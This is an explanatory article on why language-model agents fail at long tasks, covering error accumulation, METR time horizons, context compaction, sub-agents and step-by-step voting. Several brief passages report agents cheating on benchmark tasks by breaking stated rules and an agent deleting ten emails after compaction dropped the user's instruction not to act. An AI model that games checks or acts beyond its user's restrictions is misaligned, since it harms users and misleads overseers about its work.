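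Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Independent mistakes in a long calculation would also produce random errors, because each attempt would go wrong in a different place.

### One long chain or many attempts

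*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating test-time compute as a single budget, because a model can spend it on one longer chain of reasoning, on many complete attempts, or on a search through partial solutions. A longer chain lets the model build on earlier results and correct them. Separate attempts can't build on or correct one another, but an error in one doesn't affect the others.

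Combining attempts reduces only random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.3 to 0.03 and the total error from 0.4 to 0.13. Averaging more answers could not reduce the total error below the bias of 0.1.

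Majority voting has a similar limit because it makes the most common answer win more often, whether or not that answer is right. On a question with two possible answers, 11 independent votes would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 75%, but would lower it from 40% to about 25%. This may help explain why Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Limited Reasoning Space* that more votes first raised and then lowered accuracy on difficult math problems. They attribute the decline to accumulating noise, but extra votes should make the result less noisy. Extra votes can lower accuracy only on questions where a wrong answer is the most common one.

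When answers can be checked reliably, only one of several attempts needs to be correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if a check failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from allowing a second attempt, which the fixed setting did not.

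Even perfect checking can't make up for a low step accuracy on very long tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of length *H*, and its errors are independent and equally likely at every step. With *k* attempts and a perfect check, it has a 50% chance of at least one success at length

*H* × log<sub>2</sub>[1 / (1 − 2<sup>−1/*k*</sup>)].

Ten attempts extend the horizon to 3.9*H*, and a hundred extend it to only 7.2*H*. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the horizon tenfold with a single attempt. Many attempts are therefore useful for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, but much longer tasks require more accurate steps or corrections during the task.

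### What written steps cost

Writing out intermediate values reduces working-memory load, but it makes the input longer for every later step. A model that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and writes 40 tokens for each of 500 updates has 25,000 tokens to search by the end. In the attention formula used earlier, a relevant token with an advantage of 8 would have about 37% of the weight at the start and 11% at the end. Training can increase that advantage, so these figures are only illustrative.

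The reasoning text can also mislead the model, because outdated or mistaken totals stay in the context until the answer ends. Deleting the reasoning after each turn, as in the running-sum test, doesn't help within a single answer. The reasoning also uses up the output budget, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CogniLoad's longest puzzles.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tries to avoid this tradeoff by training a model to carry its state forward internally, so the context doesn't grow with each update. On two state-tracking tasks, models trained this way on short sequences handled longer ones (up to 100 updates) better than models trained to write out a chain of thought. The tasks were simple, so it isn't clear whether the method would work as well for ordinary text.

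The table sets the two remedies against the four limits.

| Limit | Larger model | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Working-memory load | Handles harder puzzles, but these also take more work. **Thin evidence** | Large gains when the model can write down each update |
| Distraction | No clear gain within two families. **Thin evidence** | Large gains for some models on logic problems, losses on some trick questions |
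| Input length | Usually less harm from filler, mainly in models from 2024. **Thin evidence** | Small gains, and accuracy still falls as inputs grow |
| Number of steps | More steps before the first error | Large gains until the output budget runs out |

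## How long agent tasks combine these limits

An agent on a long software job faces all of these demands at once. Unlike a model solving the puzzles, though, it can run tests, undo changes and try another approach. Researchers usually rate such jobs by how long they take a skilled person. This rating works well for comparing models, but it can't be used to tell which limit caused a failure.

### One bug from start to finish

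Suppose an online shop charges some customers a cent too much when they combine a discount code with a gift card. The owner asks an agent to fix this without changing the totals on old invoices or the format that the accounting software reads.

The agent has to respect those two constraints throughout the job while it keeps track of facts that change, such as which files it has edited, which tests fail and which explanations it has ruled out. These facts interact, so the agent has to consider several at once, which adds to its working-memory load. For example, a new rounding rule might fix the bug but alter the old invoices, so the agent has to consider both together before it edits anything.

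Most of the distractors come from the agent's own work. A test run may print 3,000 lines, with only four about the bug. After two rewrites, the context contains three versions of the same function, of which only the last is current. The other two look just as valid, like the older values in Wang and Sun's stream.

The context also keeps growing. If each action and its result take 2,000 tokens, 60 actions add 120,000 tokens and leave the owner's instructions that far back. The fix also depends on the diagnosis, which depends on reproducing the bug. With 99% accuracy per action and no corrections, the agent would get through 60 actions without a mistake 55% of the time.

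If the agent breaks the old invoices at action 50, the record of the run may not show why. The agent may have lost track of the constraint among the logs, failed to connect it with rounding, or made a careless edit. A tester could restart the run several times from action 49, sometimes with the logs removed and sometimes with the constraint repeated, and see which change prevents the error.

### What the puzzles leave out

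A failing test shows an agent that it has made a mistake, whereas CogniLoad gives a model no such feedback. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, lasting errors fall from 1% to 0.2% per action. The chance of getting through 60 actions without a lasting error then rises from 55% to 89%, ignoring the extra actions that repairs take. The agent can also restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't take back an email or a payment.

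Real jobs also usually have several acceptable solutions. The agent could round once at the end or do all the arithmetic in whole cents, so it can still finish the job if one approach fails.

Having to choose a plan can also make a job harder. The prompt supplied the plan in the running-sum test, but here the agent has to decide whether to patch one function or rewrite the whole calculation. A bad decision can waste every correct step that follows. Feedback can also miss errors, since a fix that breaks the old invoices will pass if no test covers them.

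### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. Its method, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating. METR fits this curve to the results:

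Pr(success) = σ(β(ln *H* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the predicted success rate is 50%, so *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

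The title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that task horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

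The 80% horizons are much shorter. In December 2025, using an older set of tasks, METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%.

### How uncertain the horizons are

The intervals are wide partly because METR has few long tasks. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR (2026) reported in a March note that none takes over 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set. The estimates also depend on the analysis, and METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

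The human times are uncertain as well. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, so it probably understates how long the harder tasks take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, finds that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

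The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon. But METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the trend, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

### Why an hour of work isn't a number of steps

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents can often write code in one attempt and have less to look up.

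Human time doesn't measure working-memory load either. Renaming a field in 200 files might take a programmer two hours. Finding out why two processes occasionally overwrite each other's data might take just as long. The first job has many easy steps that hardly depend on one another. The second may end in a one-line change, but the programmer has to keep in mind the different orders in which the two processes' steps could happen.

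METR's definition excludes some jobs that only look long. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. By that rule, the running sum from Sinha and colleagues isn't a long task, although a person spending five seconds on each of its 2,176 words would need three hours.

Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that METR took its shorter tasks from a separate collection, so they may differ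 from the longer ones in more than length.

### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are human working time. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by *H*, just as a radioactive substance decays:

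Pr(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*H*</sup>.

This is the earlier formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggests that it would hold if longer tasks had more subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task.

Solving for *t* shows how long a task can be at a required success rate *s*:

*t* = *H* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*).

If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, the model gives these figures:

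| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time could therefore complete only tasks of about half an hour with 99% reliability. Raising the 99% horizon to 40 hours would take about six doublings, or about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

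### Is the failure rate constant?

The early data fit the half-life model fairly well. METR's original 2025 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, where the half-life model predicts 19 minutes. People's success fell more slowly than the model predicts as tasks got longer, and Ord suggests that they may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

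The fit is much worse for Opus 4.5. A half-life of 4 hours and 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes. Some of the gap may be noise. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length in the range around 27 minutes, so a small change in an agent's scores there can change the estimated horizon a lot.

The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's curve, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, for example, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

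Repeated runs are stronger evidence against a single failure rate. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had a single failure rate, with a half-life of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it should have succeeded on all six runs for at most 7% of these tasks and failed on all six for at most 5%.

The failure rate could still be constant within each task but differ between tasks. Suppose the agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life for all tasks would predict 45% squared, or 20%, at eight hours. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from tasks with the 16-hour half-life. The half-life formula can therefore be too pessimistic about long tasks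 and too optimistic about short ones.

METR's curve compares whole tasks of different lengths, so it also can't show when in a run an agent failed. An agent that made its decisive mistake in the first minute of every failed run could still produce a half-life curve if longer tasks more often began with a difficult choice.

### Failures that begin with the first choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found early mistakes of this kind in a controlled setting. Their agent answered questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the network that was certain to contain a correct route. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with three ways of choosing links:

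- Greedy choice takes the link that looks best at the moment.
- Beam search keeps several of the best-looking partial routes.
- Lookahead simulates where each link leads before choosing one.

As the required routes got longer, accuracy fell quickly with greedy choice, slightly less quickly with beam search and much more slowly with lookahead. Without lookahead, the agent usually left the correct route within the first few choices and rarely recovered.

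To test whether the first choice was responsible, Wang and colleagues made it for the agent. After a correct first link, all three methods did equally well. After a "myopic trap," a link that looks good but leads to a poor part of the network, all three failed. This is better evidence than a record of where errors occurred, because the researchers changed only the first choice. But they deliberately selected traps that lead somewhere bad, so the failures partly result from that selection.

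They also prove that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly. If an agent always scores action A above action B, there is an environment where A earns nothing and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search has the same weakness, because the best route may score too low at the start for it to keep. In some of these environments, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

The proofs cover agents that choose only by immediate scores. A model can consider later consequences in its chain of thought before it acts, so the proofs don't establish the paper's broader claim that reasoning can't amount to planning. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and following links gives much less feedback than running software. In the shop example, a failing test would expose many wrong diagnoses within minutes.

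The result applies better to choices whose consequences appear late, such as a database design that turns out to be unsuitable 40 actions later. FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, seems useful for these choices. It simulates several routes, uses their outcomes to judge the first action, takes only that action and then plans again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often did better than GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

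If early choices cause most failures, the hazard rate is highest at the start of a job and falls afterward, so an agent would be more likely to finish once it had chosen a sound plan. Self-conditioning would instead raise the hazard rate as the job goes on, because a first error makes further errors more likely.

### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often they succeed on every attempt at a repeated task. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be an agent's chance of success on task *i*. Its average success rate is the mean of *p<sub>i</sub>* over all tasks, but its chance of succeeding *k* times out of *k* is the mean of *p<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>*. The table compares three imaginary agents that all average 50%. The second resembles GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon.

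| Agent | Succeeds in all six runs | Succeeds at least once in six |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| Always on a third, never on a third, half the time on the rest | 34% | 66% |
| Half the time on every task | 2% | 98% |

The first agent is easier to trust once its user knows which tasks it can do. The third agent gains the most from a second attempt if its results can be checked.

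Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from average success. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Consistency can be a problem even on short tasks. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These models averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

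Independent errors alone could produce that drop, since a model with a 3% chance of error on each attempt has an 86% chance of getting all five right. The variants could also expose questions that a model got right only in one wording. Because the questions are short, long chains of steps can't explain much of the drop, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The exam therefore shows that a high score on single tries can hide unreliability, but it doesn't test long agent tasks.

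### From benchmark tasks to real work

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success also depended on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

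These success rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons on internal work with estimates based on METR's data for matching models. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's best models, Naam gives a METR-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

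The gap is evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over to ordinary work, but these ratios probably exaggerate it. The METR-based figures are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than direct measurements by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are too vague or impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and under the half-life model its 80% horizon becomes 3.7 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, it becomes 18 times shorter, though the agent is no worse at the tasks that can be done.

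METR's tasks also differ from a company's own work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people who are new to the project. A company's own staff already know the code and may finish the same job much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

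A small test at the research organization Epoch AI suggests the same thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's rising completion rate, because an agent can fall short of that standard and still save an employee time.

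### Do puzzle scores predict agent performance?

Puzzle scores help predict which models will make better agents, but so do scores on almost any test of general ability. In *WMIP*, scores on problems with several updates predicted function-calling performance no better than scores on single sums did.

The scores don't convert into success rates on real jobs either. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with 80% success, had a predicted 50% horizon of 383 statements on CogniLoad, and had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks. There is no known formula for calculating the third figure from the first two, because the puzzles don't test whether a model chooses a good plan, notices a failed test or recovers from a mistake.

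Even a clear weakness on a puzzle may not matter to an agent that has tools. For example, a model that confuses old and new values in its context can reopen the file and read the current version. Whether it does depends on its habits and the software around it, which the puzzle doesn't measure.

Puzzles are more useful for suggesting what to change in an agent test. If a model does badly on puzzles with outdated values, a tester could give it the same software bug twice, once with its discarded versions of the code in the context and once without them. If a model does badly on long chains, the tester could give it the bug once with a test after every edit and once with only a test at the end. Puzzle scores would have predicted a specific weakness in agents if the models with the lowest scores also did worse by the largest margin when the discarded code was present or when testing came only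 at the end, whichever matched the puzzle.

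## Keeping records and checks outside the model

The agent fixing the shop's discount bug doesn't have to keep everything in its context. It can save the owner's constraints in a file, delete old test logs, send another agent to find the rounding code, and check the old invoices after every edit. Each method helps with a different limit and has its own failure mode.

| Method | Limit it relieves | What goes in | What comes out | How it breaks |
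|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, files and code | Working-memory load | Facts needed later | A record the agent can reopen | A wrong or outdated note |
| Deleting or summarizing old context | Distraction and input length | The history so far | A shorter history | A lost fact or constraint |
| Sub-agents and recursive calls | Input length | One part of the job | Only the answer | A bad split |
| Checked steps | Number of steps | One step and the current state | A result that passed a check or a vote | An error that the check misses |

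### Notes, files and code

A note in a file does the same job as a written step in a chain of thought, but it remains available when software deletes earlier text from the model's context. Code can also update the record. If a program keeps Leo's score in a variable, the model only has to enter each gain or loss correctly.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, compared facts in the prompt with facts in an external database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about drugs and their targets correctly with up to 7,000 facts in the prompt, which nearly filled its context window. Wang and Sun's models failed with far less text, probably because the entries in their tests kept replacing one another, while each drug fact had a unique label and never changed. The database was also always right, and it still worked at 10,000 facts, which no longer fit in the prompt. With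 7,000 facts, a question cost $0.002 with the database and $0.57 without it. For Claude's direct lookups, the database therefore saved money but prevented no errors as long as the facts fit in the window. It made more difference for GPT-4o, which got every answer wrong with 3,000 facts in the prompt, and on questions that required combining several facts, where accuracy was 78.9% with the database and 31.6% with the facts in the prompt.

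A note can also preserve a mistake. If the agent writes "the bug is in the tax module" before testing the idea, a later reader can't tell that it was a guess.

Even a complete record may go unused or distract the agent. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saved an agent's full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. No model clearly improved. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from 38% to about 24%. They used only three papers and ran each twice, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

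### Deleting old results

Context editing removes selected parts of the history. Usually the software keeps a record of each action but replaces the action's old output with a short placeholder. This would clear the shop agent's 3,000-line test logs, and the agent could run the tests again if it needed them. Deleting old answers can also reduce self-conditioning. The method fails when the agent can't recover a deleted output, such as the log of a crash that happened only once.

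Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing, which clears old results, improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Adding a memory tool, which lets Claude read and write files that last between conversations, raised the gain to 39%. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. In a 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have overflowed the context window. That benefit comes from having more room, whether or not the old results were distracting.

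On software tasks, hiding old outputs works about as well as having a model write a summary. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of tasks when the software hid old outputs and 53.8% with summaries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, the figures were 35.6% and 36.0%.

### What a summary loses

Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the same model. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent could continue from such a summary. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each task partway through, and had a model cut the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had left.

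The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models that wrote the summaries, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. The results depended on the type of task and on when compaction happened.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with neither history nor summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
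| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so it can lose more as the search goes on, while a coding agent's edits are saved in files. The last column shows how far the coding agent got with those files alone. Early in a coding task, also giving it the summary did not help.

The agent repeated finished work more often when a summary left out something important. In other failures, the summary presented an untested idea as settled. This was more common when the agent stopped too early than when it ran out of actions.

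These figures probably overstate how much compaction hurts performance in practice. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task passes a filter requiring three successes in three attempts about half the time, so some of the continuations might have failed even with the full history. The limit on actions also left agents little room to take a slower route. And the coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when they were compacted, which is far too short to need compaction.

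Salle and colleagues tested compaction on tasks long enough to need it, triggering a summary at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made little difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 60% at 260,000 tokens or more. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so repeated summaries did little to lower GPT-5.4's performance.

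Performance can depend on which model writes the summary. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 59% to 43% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 38% to 18%, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. Removing the reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same 16 points but didn't hurt the other two. *CompactionRL* (2026) also reports that changing only the summarizer made a large difference in task success.

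### Lost constraints

An agent can lose track of rules while its score stays stable, if the score doesn't measure them. In one of the tests by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the old program in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth about two, despite instructions to include constraints. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries can't explain why they started.

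In 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of the users' feature requests but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a requested feature from the half-finished code, but an instruction not to touch a file leaves no trace there.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The agent complied at first, but the summary then left out the restriction. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted 10 emails. In one group of tests, the summaries kept at most 28.6% of such restrictions. Losses were much lower in the real coding sessions, but those sessions involved different models and a different mix of instructions.

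Repeated summaries make the problem worse. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual project rules into a simulated conversation and found that 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If each round had kept 91% of what remained, 75% would have survived all three. The later summaries had to compress the conversation more, which may explain the faster loss.

Their result for facts is harder to accept. They had Claude condense 2,000 drug facts into about 3,000 characters, and it then answered 40% of their questions correctly. Even at 15 characters per fact, the summary could hold only a tenth of the facts, so the questions can't have been representative of all 2,000.

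Software can protect the original instructions by copying them unchanged into the context after each compaction. Chen and colleagues did this, so the failures in their test came from losing or distorting other information. Rules that the user adds later need the same protection, so something must first identify them as rules.

### Sub-agents and recursive calls

A sub-agent receives one part of a job and works in its own context. It might read 40 files and return only the name of the function that rounds discounts, so the contents of the other files never enter the main agent's context. In a recursive call, a model passes part of its problem to another model call, which can divide that part again. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes these calls as returning only the answer to the parent computation.

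In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The main model initially sees only basic information, such as the prompt's length and its opening words. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece, and the program stores the results. The main model can therefore run a loop over thousands of entries without reading them all itself.

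The table shows scores in percent for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the recursive calls. CodeQA questions are about a codebase, and BrowseComp-Plus questions take several documents to answer. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair.

| Test | Tokens in prompt | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Coding agent, text in a file | Text in a variable, no extra calls | With recursive calls |
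|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 64 | 58 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0 | 71 | 94 | 88 | 91 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44 | 46 | 52 | 36 | 56 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 44 | 58 |

In the first two tests, some or all prompts were too long for GPT-5's context window, and an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did as well as the recursive system. Most of the gain in these tests came from keeping the text outside the context. The recursive system had its largest lead over the other methods on OOLONG-Pairs, where the prompt fit easily but the answer depended on a huge number of comparisons. On OOLONG, the gain over GPT-5 alone amounts to 6 of 50 questions, while the average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.43. The comparison with compaction is uneven because the smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

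More recursion sometimes lowered scores. Qwen3-Coder scored 36% on OOLONG alone and 48% with one level of recursive calls, but only 26% with two levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to faulty code, since a sub-call that writes its own code can fail in the same way as the main model.

Dividing a problem badly can produce worse results than not dividing it at all. On a test of long reasoning problems, the recursive system raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its math score from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, those two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%. The large gains in chess and logic may come as much from running code as from recursion.

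Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams did up to 9.2% better at web navigation, where agents can explore separately, but 39% to 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step constrains the next. When agents worked independently and nothing checked their results, errors grew 17.2-fold.

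Teams also tend to use more tokens, which can make them look better than they are. In the preregistered experiment in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams scored 13 and 22 points lower than a single agent with the same token budget in the two settings that should have favored teams. Without a limit, teams at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also finds that single agents do better at equal thinking budgets, but teams can become competitive when the single agent's context is degraded.

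### Voting on every step

A shorter context may make each step more accurate, but small errors still add up over a long task. One remedy is to run the model several times on the same step and accept the majority answer before moving on.

Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if at least two answers are wrong. In the worst case, where wrong answers always agree, the chance is

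3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

By the earlier horizon formula, this raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times as many calls.

If a tenth of the errors are shared, all three answers are wrong together on 0.1% of steps, and voting can't remove those errors. The other errors, at 0.9% per answer, outvote the right answer on about 0.024% of steps. The total error rate is about 0.124%, and the horizon falls to about 560 steps. Even with unlimited votes, it couldn't exceed about 690. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also identifies shared failures as a limit on how much adding agents can help.

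### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting at each step to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

Each call handled one move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which were included in the next prompt.

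MAKER kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If an answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree, the right answer gains a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. Without voting, the same error rate would produce about a thousand mistakes over the full puzzle. Splitting the task is therefore not enough by itself, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found when Gemini still failed at around 8 disks.

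The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, but answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model sometimes read one list backward and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. Two answers with this move wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for the illegal move. The format check confirmed that all 20 disks were present but not that the move was legal. A few lines of code could have rejected both answers without a vote.

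A pilot test of 10,000 sampled steps had found none that two runs both got wrong. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be only about one such step even if a tenth of the errors were shared, so the pilot was too small to rule out the problem that later appeared.

### What the experiment cost and what it left out

The full run used at least three calls per move, for a total of more than 3.1 million. One of the shortest answers was 256 tokens, so the total output was probably at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A short program can print the same moves for almost nothing, but the aim was to test whether language models could carry out the steps.

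The cost rises slightly faster than the number of steps, because a longer task needs a larger voting lead. Requesting more moves per call is much less efficient, since a vote is useful only if every move in the batch is right. With 99% step accuracy and a 95% target for the full puzzle, the paper's formula gives a cost about twice as high for 100 moves per call as for one, and about 17,000 times as high for 1,000.

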